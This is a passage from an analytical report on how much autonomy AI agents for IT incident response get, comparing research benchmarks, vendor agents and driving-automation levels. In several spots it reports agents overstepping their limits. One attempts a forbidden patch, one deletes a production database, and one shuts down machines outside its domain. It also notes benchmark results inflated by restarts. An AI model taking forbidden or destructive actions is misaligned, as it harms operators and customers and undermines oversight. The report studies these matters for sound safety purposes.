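| L3 | Carries out an action that a person has approved | Approved action | 0 |
| L4 | Investigates and carries out reversible actions approved in advance | Bounded automatic | 2 |

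They also graded the evidence for each system:

- **E0:** a proposal without a test.
- **E1:** a test on public or constructed data, including faults that researchers inject on purpose.
- **E2:** a replay of past production incidents.
- **E3:** a deployment or user study, which shows that people use the system but not that outcomes improve.
- **E4:** a controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm.

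Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation, and none has E4 evidence. The survey's only E4 result is for Narya, which doesn't use a language model. According to Zhao and colleagues, evidence gets thinner as systems get more authority because testing automatic action exposes production to the errors the test is meant to measure.

The two systems at L4 are STRATUS, with E1 evidence, and Nissist, with E3. Nissist finds repairs in troubleshooting guides and records of earlier incidents. It carries out the actions its software supports and leaves the rest to the engineer on call. Its evaluation was a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and did not analyse rollback. Its place at L4 is debatable because the paper's title describes it as a "copilot". Its higher evidence grade doesn't mean it is safer than STRATUS, because a study of five incidents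 can reveal very little about rare harm.

The audit covers published research and excludes claims that appear only in marketing. Google's AI Operator, Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent are not among the 22, and all but one of the audited papers date from 2025 or earlier. None of the 22 is at L3, although approved action is common in commercial practice. The audit is a good guide to what researchers have tested, but it understates what agents already do in companies.

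### How STRATUS undoes its failed repairs

STRATUS comes from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide the work among four agents:

1. A detection agent notices a failure.
2. A diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Like the detection agent, it can read but not change anything.
3. A mitigation agent records the state of the system, then carries out a plan of up to 20 commands.
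4. If the plan has made the failure worse, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last one.

If the failure persists, STRATUS can return to the starting state and try another plan, up to nine times. Zhao and colleagues place STRATUS at L4, but it also fits the self-directed stage because it can work out a new plan after each failure.

STRATUS uses a severity score, *μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*, to decide whether a plan has made things worse. *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments, *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS keeps a change only if *μ* is no higher than before the plan started, and otherwise restores the earlier state. Severity after any number of attempts therefore cannot exceed its value at the start. Chen and colleagues call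 this rule "transactional no-regression".

The rule allows severity to rise during an attempt. In one example, a repair with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents see only the severity before and after the attempt, which is 15 both times, but customers would have experienced the rise to 30.

The guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent changes the system at the same time. A lock prevents simultaneous changes by STRATUS's own agents, but it would not stop an engineer from changing a setting by hand. The undo might then erase that change, as restoring a saved copy did in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments.

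STRATUS blocks actions it cannot undo, such as deleting a namespace (a group of programs and settings). It makes some destructive actions reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to an application's own data and effects outside the system are still hard to undo perfectly, and that their rules may miss some destructive actions. In the payment service, STRATUS could restore the old settings after a bad change, but it could not take back an email to a customer or recover payments that a restart had interrupted.

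Retrying an action can itself have permanent effects. *UndoBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faults mid-action, gives the example of a payment tool that returns an error without showing whether the charge went through. An agent that retries without checking may charge the account twice.

### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using GPT-4o. The table gives the share of problems each version repaired.

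| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved far more problems when it could undo failed attempts. It solved two of 13 problems on the first attempt, three with retries alone, and nine with both retries and undo. Because there were only 13 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the highest success rate, nine of 13, runs from 39% to 91%.

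Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed program removed the fault, because the software that injected the fault did not recognise the restarted program. Chen and colleagues note that a restart may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting.

Retries also take time. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the next-best agent. The engineer in the payment outage took 12 minutes to respond, so a 13.5-minute run would offset much of the time saved by acting without approval.

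*AOI* (2026) criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. Its own design separates the component that reasons from the one that runs commands, and limits the latter to a strict list of commands. Evidence for either design outside the laboratory is limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which maps reliability research, lists rollback of agent actions among practices for agent applications, but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from repositories and testbeds.

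### From 11% to 100%

In OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, agents must find the root causes of 335 failures using more than 68 gigabytes of recorded data. The failures are already over, so the benchmark doesn't test repairs. The best solve rate in Zhao and colleagues' survey is 11.34%, though scores on such tests go out of date quickly.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on STRATUS, describe a benchmark that tests agents on running systems. It has 90 problems, each with a working application, simulated customer traffic and at least one fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. It can also add harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers without help. SREGym hides the fault-injecting software from the agent, which makes cheating harder than in ITBench.

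One problem involves retries like those in the payment outage. The application's programs wait only 50 milliseconds for each other's responses and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes every request time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends.

The agent submits a diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. A run counts as an end-to-end success only if the diagnosis and the repair are both correct.

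With models available in spring 2026, end-to-end success ranged from 27% to 61%. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 28% on the 13 problems with failures that earlier benchmarks had not included. It scored 49% on the same problems with disturbances added, so results on so few problems vary a lot. When a disk returned read errors, every agent diagnosed a software fault, and none suggested checking the disk.

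By October 2026, Cognition's operations agent, Devin Oncall, had scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of SREGym with 17 faults. It did so with both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The best score with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a few months earlier, was 45%. A rival agent, CloudThinker, also scored 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so better models probably explain much of the gain.

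An agent with a perfect score on 17 faults could still fail in up to 16% of real incidents, at 95% confidence, even if the faults were a random sample of those incidents. That rate is within the limit for restarting copies of the payment service, but about 80 times the limit for an action that could corrupt payment records.

### When faults keep coming

Agents do much worse when faults overlap and time is short. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at once. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes. The agent wakes every two minutes and gets a growing list of alerts. It earns credit for grouping the alerts that belong together, finding the cause and repairing the fault before it ends.

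The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A fixed-rule program with no language model came second with 33.5. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before rolling the service back. The rollback came two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late to take effect.

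These scores are compatible with the 100% on SREGym-Lite. Tian and colleagues used older models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, spent less than $8 per run and deliberately made the hour harder than a typical one in production. Newer models would probably do better. The test shows that an agent can diagnose a fault correctly but be too slow to repair it. A benchmark that presents one incident at a time with a generous time limit can miss this problem.

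### Why repairing injected faults doesn't measure harm

SREGym's final check is whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Its customers are simulated and no colleague is changing the same system by hand, so an agent could pass with a repair that would charge real customers twice or erase a colleague's work. Every problem also contains a fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would change a healthy service after a false alarm.

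Injected faults also differ from natural ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents can develop gradually, overlap, or come from a policy or an outside supplier. Researchers usually know the cause of an injected fault and have confirmed that the system can recover from it. In GitHub's failover, by contrast, engineers had to choose between a longer outage and losing some customers' data.

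SRE-Marathon comes closer to measuring harm because Tian and colleagues ran the same faults without an agent and compared the effect on users. In six of 18 combinations of method and language model, users were worse off with the agent than without it, though in one of the six the difference was under 1%. In the worst combination, the agent increased slow and failed requests by about half. The fixed-rule program increased them by 11%.

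A company cannot replay a production incident without the agent in this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting in shadow mode, in which the agent investigates live incidents but changes nothing, and then allowing narrow, reversible actions on a small part of production. Shadow mode can show how often the agent would have chosen a different repair from the engineer, but only the second step shows what the agent's repairs do. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to shadow mode if it attempted more unsupported actions or if the data available to it changed. This rule for withdrawing permission to act is clearer than any Google has published for AI Operator.

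### Correlation mistaken for cause

Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said in the QCon London talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI is superhuman at observing logs and traces and can read far more data than an engineer, but still struggles to tell causation from correlation. Palcuie also argued that automated agents could not yet replace human judgement.

Clark and colleagues found the same weakness. In one SREGym problem, a wrong password kept a program from logging in to its database. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the program's memory limit was low. One agent mentioned the password command several times but still concluded that a memory shortage was the cause.

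Stricter scoring makes the gap more visible. On OpenRCA 2.0, according to Zhao and colleagues, 76% of answers named the right service, but 61.5% had a verified path from cause to symptom and only 20.7% identified the complete set of root causes. ITBench-AA, a benchmark described by Hugging Face, deducts points when a model lists symptoms that merely coincided with the true cause. Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, led the benchmark's operations test with 47%.

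In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Some applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others kept trying fixes until one worked. Such repairs help customers during an outage, but they make a record of successful repairs weaker evidence for promotion, because an agent that has relied on restarts may fail when a restart doesn't fix the fault.

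As of October 2026, according to Rachleff and colleagues, agents still stopped at the first plausible cause in production investigations, even though Devin Oncall had a perfect score on SREGym-Lite. They added a second agent that checks the first one's reasoning for neglected evidence and for correlations treated as causes. A recent release, for example, is only a lead. In the payment outage, the comparison with the ten copies still running the old version gave strong evidence that the release was the cause.

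### How much authority customers give

Cognition's customers give Devin Oncall different amounts of autonomy. At RV Tech, a joint venture of the carmakers Rivian and Volkswagen, it collects logs and analyses problems, and engineers review the results. At the software company Reducto, it often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a code change, before it pages an engineer. At the investment platform AngelList, it handled 50% of incidents from start to finish on its own.

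AngelList's 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an incident or as handling one. If 40 out of 100 incidents are false alarms or resolve on their own, an agent could handle 50 while repairing only 10. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the agent's changes made an incident worse.

There are few independent figures on how many organisations allow automatic changes. Vendors mostly publish totals, such as the thousands of alerts that Devin Oncall handles each day, which don't separate automatic changes from approved ones. If researchers only asked companies whether they allow automatic changes, a company that lets an agent restart test servers and one that lets it move production databases would both answer yes. Researchers would need to ask which actions the agent may take on which systems, and how many it took last month without approval.

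## Driving automation levels compared with IT operations

Researchers could compare agents' authority more easily if companies described it in the same terms. The car industry has shared a scale since 2014, when SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued J3016. Google's levels for AI Operator look much like it, numbered from zero up to full automation. But SAE's levels only describe how a person and a machine divide the driving. Whether a driverless car may use public roads is a separate decision, which a government department makes in California.

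### How SAE divides the driving

The table combines the summary in the current (2026) edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* with the roles set out in the previous (2021) edition.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watches the road | Takes over on failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | No set limits |
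| 1 | Feature does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Defined conditions |
| 2 | Feature | Person | Person | Defined conditions |
| 3 | Feature | Feature | Person, after an alert or an obvious fault | Defined conditions |
| 4 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Defined conditions |
| 5 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Wherever people can drive |

A feature is one function, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 automatic parking. The level at any moment depends on which feature is on.

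At Level 2 the person must watch the road all the time, even though the car steers and brakes. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but has to respond to an alert. If a radar sensor fails, for example, a Level 3 feature alerts the person to take over while it slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds.

When a Level 4 feature can't continue, it brings the car to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, without relying on anyone to respond. SAE calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Depending on the fault and the road, the car could pull onto the shoulder or stop in the lane.

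A driving feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the area. One of SAE's examples is a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on well-marked roads that are not under construction. Level 3 and Level 4 features are supposed to detect the limits of their domain and not operate outside it.

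SAE notes that describing a feature accurately takes both a level and a domain, except at Levels 0 and 5. An operations agent's description also needs both. Calling the payment agent "bounded automatic" is incomplete unless the company adds that it may restart up to four copies of one service, and perhaps only while the logs are working and no failover is under way. Microsoft's agent had in effect left its domain without detecting it when it shut down virtual machines after the logging service had failed.

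### What a level leaves out

SAE describes its levels as categories, with no ranking by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than such a shuttle. A manufacturer can also go to Level 4 without first selling a Level 3 feature.

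The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's automation level based on what its designers intend, so no set of tests can confirm the level and poor performance doesn't change it. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still supposed to take over. SAE rules out fractions such as 2.5 because a feature either needs a person as its backup or it doesn't.

Two of the stages used for operations agents have no counterpart on this scale. Warning systems would belong to the advice stage, but SAE excludes them because they do none of the driving. The scale also has no level at which the car proposes each manoeuvre and waits for approval. Google's L2 works this way, whereas a car at SAE Level 2 acts continuously while a person watches and corrects it. That kind of supervision would work badly for many IT changes. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly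 for an engineer to notice the command, understand it and intervene.

A car that has already stopped can request help, though. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops in front of a large object. A person at a remote site looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving.

### Permission to drive in California

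SAE classifies a Level 4 feature as Level 4 even when it is being tested with a person ready to take the wheel. The feature's design is the same during the test, but the car has less authority to drive on its own. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls that authority through permits.

California rules adopted in April 2026 require a company to test its autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for a permit to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum test distance in each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also present a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

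The minimum distance alone is weak evidence of safety. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles (an invented round number), a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 61% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. A company would need about three million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its car was at least as safe as those drivers. Driving the minimum distance can reveal frequent faults, but ruling out rare ones requires other evidence.

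Few companies reach the last stage, driverless deployment. According to a California State Assembly paper with figures up to November 2025, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver. Only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment.

A permit also covers a specific area and vehicle. The DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, but CBS News reported that the company also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission before it could carry passengers in San Diego. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a revised passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. An operations agent can change just as much when its vendor replaces the language model, but in most companies no outside body has to approve the change.

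### Cruise and Waymo lose authority

In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The DMV concluded that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting the next day. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition. As with Azure's service healing in 2012, the automation carried out a normal safety routine in a situation where it did harm.

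On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two main grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it fell back to the first stage. The second ground matters because a regulator depends on what a company reports, whereas an operator deciding about its own agent can read the logs directly.

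The restriction on Waymo three years later was narrower. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It voluntarily suspended them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In July, also by its own decision, it began restoring them, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

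The problem recurred on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV had already required corrective measures, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency judged them insufficient. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment and driverless testing permits.

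City service continued, and so did freeway tests with a trained person behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and that it has given no date for lifting it. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, although the DMV has no authority there.

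The DMV acted on the cars' behaviour without waiting for a crash, as Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury. A company could likewise reduce an operations agent's autonomy after a harmless mistake, such as trying to restart a service that a colleague is repairing. Like the DMV, it could withdraw only the affected kind of work, since an agent that misreads database faults may still be good at restarting web servers.

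The case also supports having someone other than the operator decide on a promotion. In July, Waymo itself judged that its cars were ready to return to freeways, and within four months they were entering closures again. One case can't show that a regulator would have judged better, and the DMV's earlier measures had not worked either.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo has the kind of outcome evidence that IT operations agents lack. It compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter.

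The analysis measures crashes per mile driven and compares Waymo with human drivers, while the public reports of agents deleting data give neither a rate nor a comparison group. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a made-up rate, they would have had 270 such crashes over this distance and Waymo about 49. Allowing only for chance, the reduction would then be between 76% and 87%. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable, because they have to match in roads, places and times of day. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

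An accurate average can hide a dangerous exception. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of Waymo's miles were near freeway construction and that its cars had five times as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers. If they had 87% fewer everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be about 82%. The freeway ban is thus consistent with Waymo's good overall record. An IT agent's record should likewise be broken down by type of action.

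California also requires companies to report how often a safety driver takes control during tests. The California DMV warns that these disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. Cautious drivers intervene more often, and difficult routes require more interventions. Similarly, the share of an operations agent's proposals that engineers reject depends partly on how cautious the engineers are and how difficult the work is.

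An IT counterpart to Waymo's figure would be minutes of customer harm per automatic action, compared with the harm when engineers handle similar incidents. It would also have to include harm from incidents the agent leaves alone, because otherwise an agent that never acted would get a perfect score. The human baseline is the difficult part, because most companies keep their incident records private and define incidents in their own way, whereas police and insurers record road crashes.

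### Where IT services differ from cars

Unlike a moving car, an IT agent can often wait for approval. The engineer in the payment outage needs 12 minutes to respond, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers 13 miles in that time. Nobody can approve each manoeuvre at that speed, so people need evidence that a driverless car works before they let it drive alone. An IT company can have engineers approve each of an agent's actions for months before letting it act alone. Some IT work, like driving, leaves no time for approval. Google's advertising database had 30 seconds for a failover, which is too short for a person to wake up and read a request.

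Waiting is safe only if the system is in an acceptable state while it waits. A stopped car has reached its minimal risk condition, but a failover stopped halfway may leave a database with no primary. An agent's designers therefore have to work out in advance a safe stopping point for each type of action.

Many IT actions can also be undone. An error rate of about 11% was tolerable in Microsoft's automatic indexing, but no road authority could accept a car that got 11% of its turns wrong. Being able to undo mistakes is the strongest reason to let agents act alone earlier than cars, but only for reversible actions. A duplicate payment that a customer has already seen, or a deleted volume without an independent backup, is more like a car crash because it can't be fully reversed.

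In IT, evidence from one place is also less likely to apply in another than it is in driving. Lane markings, traffic lights and the behaviour of other drivers have much in common from one city to the next, although a good record on city streets did not show whether Waymo's cars could handle freeway closures. Two companies' payment systems may share almost nothing, and a restart that is harmless at any time in one may lose the payments in progress in the other. A vendor's success rate across all its customers is therefore a poor guide to what its agent will do in a particular system, and each customer has to build up at least part of the record again.

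A single mistake can also spread much further in IT operations than on the road. An agent's command can reach every copy of a service within a second, whereas a car can hit only what is near it. When AWS's automation emptied one DNS record in October 2025, programs throughout a region could no longer find the database service. Cars do share software, which is probably why three Waymo vehicles entered the same closure, but each still had to drive there. IT operations therefore need a separate limit on blast radius, such as Google's hourly caps, however good the agent's average record is.

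Finally, driverless cars and IT agents differ in who decides how much they can do on their own. Waymo can reopen California's freeways to its driverless cars only when the DMV agrees. A customer of Azure SRE Agent can give the agent more autonomy by changing a setting, and Microsoft can do so by changing a default. Emergency officials in California can also order driverless cars out of an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. In IT, only the operator or its suppliers can normally give such an order.

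### Does European law require permission?

The three EU laws that could plausibly require a company to get a regulator's permission before it promotes an operations agent do not require it. They are the AI Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance (DORA), and NIS2, a directive on the security of important networks and services.

The AI Act treats AI in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Act's introduction gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that restarts a payment service is unlikely to qualify. Even when a system does qualify, its provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires that people can oversee and stop the system, which still allows it to act without approval.

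DORA comes closest to regulating promotion. It requires banks, payment institutions and other financial companies to record, test, assess and internally approve changes to their IT systems. More detailed rules under DORA require the people or teams who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it. An agent that wrote, approved and carried out its own rollback would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A company could argue that it had approved a narrow class of rollbacks in advance, as it might for any routine change. That argument is much weaker for a self-directed agent, because nobody can review its plan before it makes one.

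NIS2 covers cloud providers, data centres and DNS services, among others. Their management must approve and oversee their measures against security risks. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Authorities can then issue binding instructions, which could include restrictions on an agent. Authorities can therefore demote an agent, but in most cases only after an agent has contributed to an incident serious enough to report.

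California's permit system would be difficult to copy for IT operations. The DMV deals with a few dozen companies whose cars all use the same roads. A regulator of operations agents would deal with thousands of companies, each with its own services and a list of permitted actions that might change every week. Reviewing each agent's promotion would be slow, and the reviewers would know less about the service than the people who run it. It would be more practical to require companies to have different people request and approve a promotion, as DORA does for changes.

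### TM Forum's levels for telecom networks

Telecom companies have the closest thing in IT to a shared scale. TM Forum, an association of network operators and their suppliers, grades network automation from Level 0 to Level 5. It looks at whether people, the system or both do each of five tasks: carrying out changes, collecting information about the network, analysing it, deciding what to do and setting the goals.

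At Level 3 the system carries out changes and collects information, while people still share the analysis and decisions with it. At Level 4 the system also does the analysis and makes the decisions, and people still help set the goals. At Level 5 it handles every scenario without people. As on SAE's scale, the lower levels apply only to selected conditions, so anyone citing "Level 4" needs to specify which part of the network and which type of work it refers to.

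To score a network, assessors divide a process such as fault handling into tasks, score each task by how much of it the system does, and take a weighted average. The result can be a fractional level such as 3.4, which SAE would not allow. The average can hide who makes the most important decision. For example, a process with ten equally weighted tasks, nine at Level 4 and one at Level 1, scores 3.7. If the Level 1 task is choosing the repair, people still make every decision that affects customers. Another network could also score 3.7 while its software chose most repairs alone.

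Operators usually assess themselves, sometimes together with the suppliers whose products they are scoring, and both have a reason to prefer a high score. TM Forum has begun to validate some results. A validated score is easier to believe, but it does not authorize software to decide on more repairs. The operator can authorize that without a score or anyone else's consent.

China Mobile, one of the largest operators, aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. Other operators that announced Level 4 in 2025 and 2026 generally did so for selected scenarios, such as handling faults in one type of network. The levels are based on how much of the work software does, so an operator could raise its score by letting software decide on more repairs, even if a growing share of them went wrong. TM Forum has separate indicators for results such as repair time. A Level 4 claim is much more informative when the operator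 also publishes those results and the number of outages its automatic changes caused.

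## Industrial control compared with IT operations

Scales of automation are older than driverless cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers can share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is best known for a scale of ten levels, which later researchers usually give in roughly this form:

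| Level | What the computer does | Closest stage for an operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Approved action |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | None |
| 7 | Acts, then tells a person | Bounded automatic or self-directed |
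| 8 | Acts, and tells a person only if asked | Bounded automatic or self-directed |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person only if it chooses to | Bounded automatic or self-directed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | None |

At level 6, the agent acts unless somebody objects within a set period. This veto period is useful only if it is longer than the time a person needs to respond. For example, the payment agent could announce at 14:31 that it will roll back the release at 14:36. But the engineer needs 12 minutes to wake up and read the evidence, so the agent would in effect act alone after a five-minute delay.

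All ten levels are about choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent that searches logs but changes nothing has no obvious place on the scale, even though it may do most of the work of an investigation.

### Four functions in one incident

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, closed this gap by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the payment outage, an agent that may restart up to four copies at a time but must ask before a rollback would have this profile:

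| Function | What the agent does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects memory use, logs and recent releases | Nothing |
| Analysing | Compares the copies running the old and new versions | Can question the diagnosis |
| Deciding | Chooses restarts alone, proposes the rollback | Approves or rejects the rollback |
| Acting | Sends both commands | Can interrupt them |

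A profile like this can show an imbalance that a single level would not. In 2018, GitHub's Orchestrator decided and acted without a person, but it did too little analysis to detect that the applications could not work with a primary database on the other coast. Either more analysis or less authority to decide would have corrected the imbalance.

### What automation leaves to people

Automating part of a job also changes the rest of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Operators then have to take over mainly when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than normal work, but they have had less practice.

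Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The engineer in the payment outage has 12 minutes, including the time it takes to wake up.

Asking people to watch the automation does not solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

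Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the payment agent restarts a few leaking copies whenever their memory is nearly full. Payments might stay fast for days, until a busy evening when the memory fills faster than the agent can restart the copies. Only then would the engineer discover the fault, days after it began. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual trends and to fail obviously. For the payment agent, an alert on the number of restarts per day would do part of this.

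Bainbridge drew on earlier research and ran no new experiment. A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch provides more direct evidence. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends it. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each study, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones.

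The average score was +0.51 for routine work and, based on nine studies, −0.34 for manual work after the automation failed. People also tended to know less about the state of the system when automation did more. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The scores measure how consistent the pattern was, so a company can't use them to estimate how much slower its engineers would be.

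The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown was strongest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six studies that covered this change, the scores were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. However, only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on little evidence.

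If the boundary is real, an operations agent crosses it by recommending a rollback, even if it can't change anything, but not by showing the memory comparison and letting the engineer choose. The risk to an engineer's skills can therefore begin before the agent has permission to act.

Most participants in the 18 studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with professional operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. By their measure, operators understood the situation better when the automation did more.

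Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the simulated plant failed in that study, but the automation never did and kept helping the operators. They also point out that each condition had only eight crews, that nobody measured routine performance, and that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. They conclude that the question is still open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to spend less time on artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face.

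Both kinds of failure are common in IT. If the payment service breaks but the agent works, the nuclear study suggests that more help need not leave engineers worse off. The meta-analysis is more relevant when the agent is wrong or when an outage cuts off its language model.

A study published in 2025, in which 192 participants did a simulated air traffic control task, suggests a partial remedy. Some participants had automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft, and others also had a simpler system that highlighted those conflicts. When the automatic resolution failed, participants with working highlights noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those without highlights. When the highlights failed too, participants who had relied on them missed the problem more often than those who had never had them. An alarm that measures payment times independently of the agent could help an engineer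 notice a bad repair, provided the alarm doesn't fail at the same time as the agent.

Work on AI agents has begun to find similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they rarely caught defects as on tasks where they often did, so an engineer's confidence is a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and argues that supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it. The paper discusses measuring how well people supervise, but warns that employers could use the same data to judge their staff.

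Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. An IT company could have engineers handle one minor incident in ten without the agent. Google, which considers it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep pace, would probably object to the cost. But the most reliable agents would leave engineers with the least practice, and Bainbridge expected the most successful automation to need the most spending on training.

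### A separate system that shuts the process down

Many chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, in addition to an operator and a main controller, to prevent the worst accidents. It consists of its own sensors, a simple logic unit, and valves or switches. If a measurement passes a limit, the system brings the process to a safe state. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, it might shut off the steam when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the main controller's commands.

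IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, grades each safety function by its average probability of failing when the plant needs it. For functions needed no more than once a year, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) means a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

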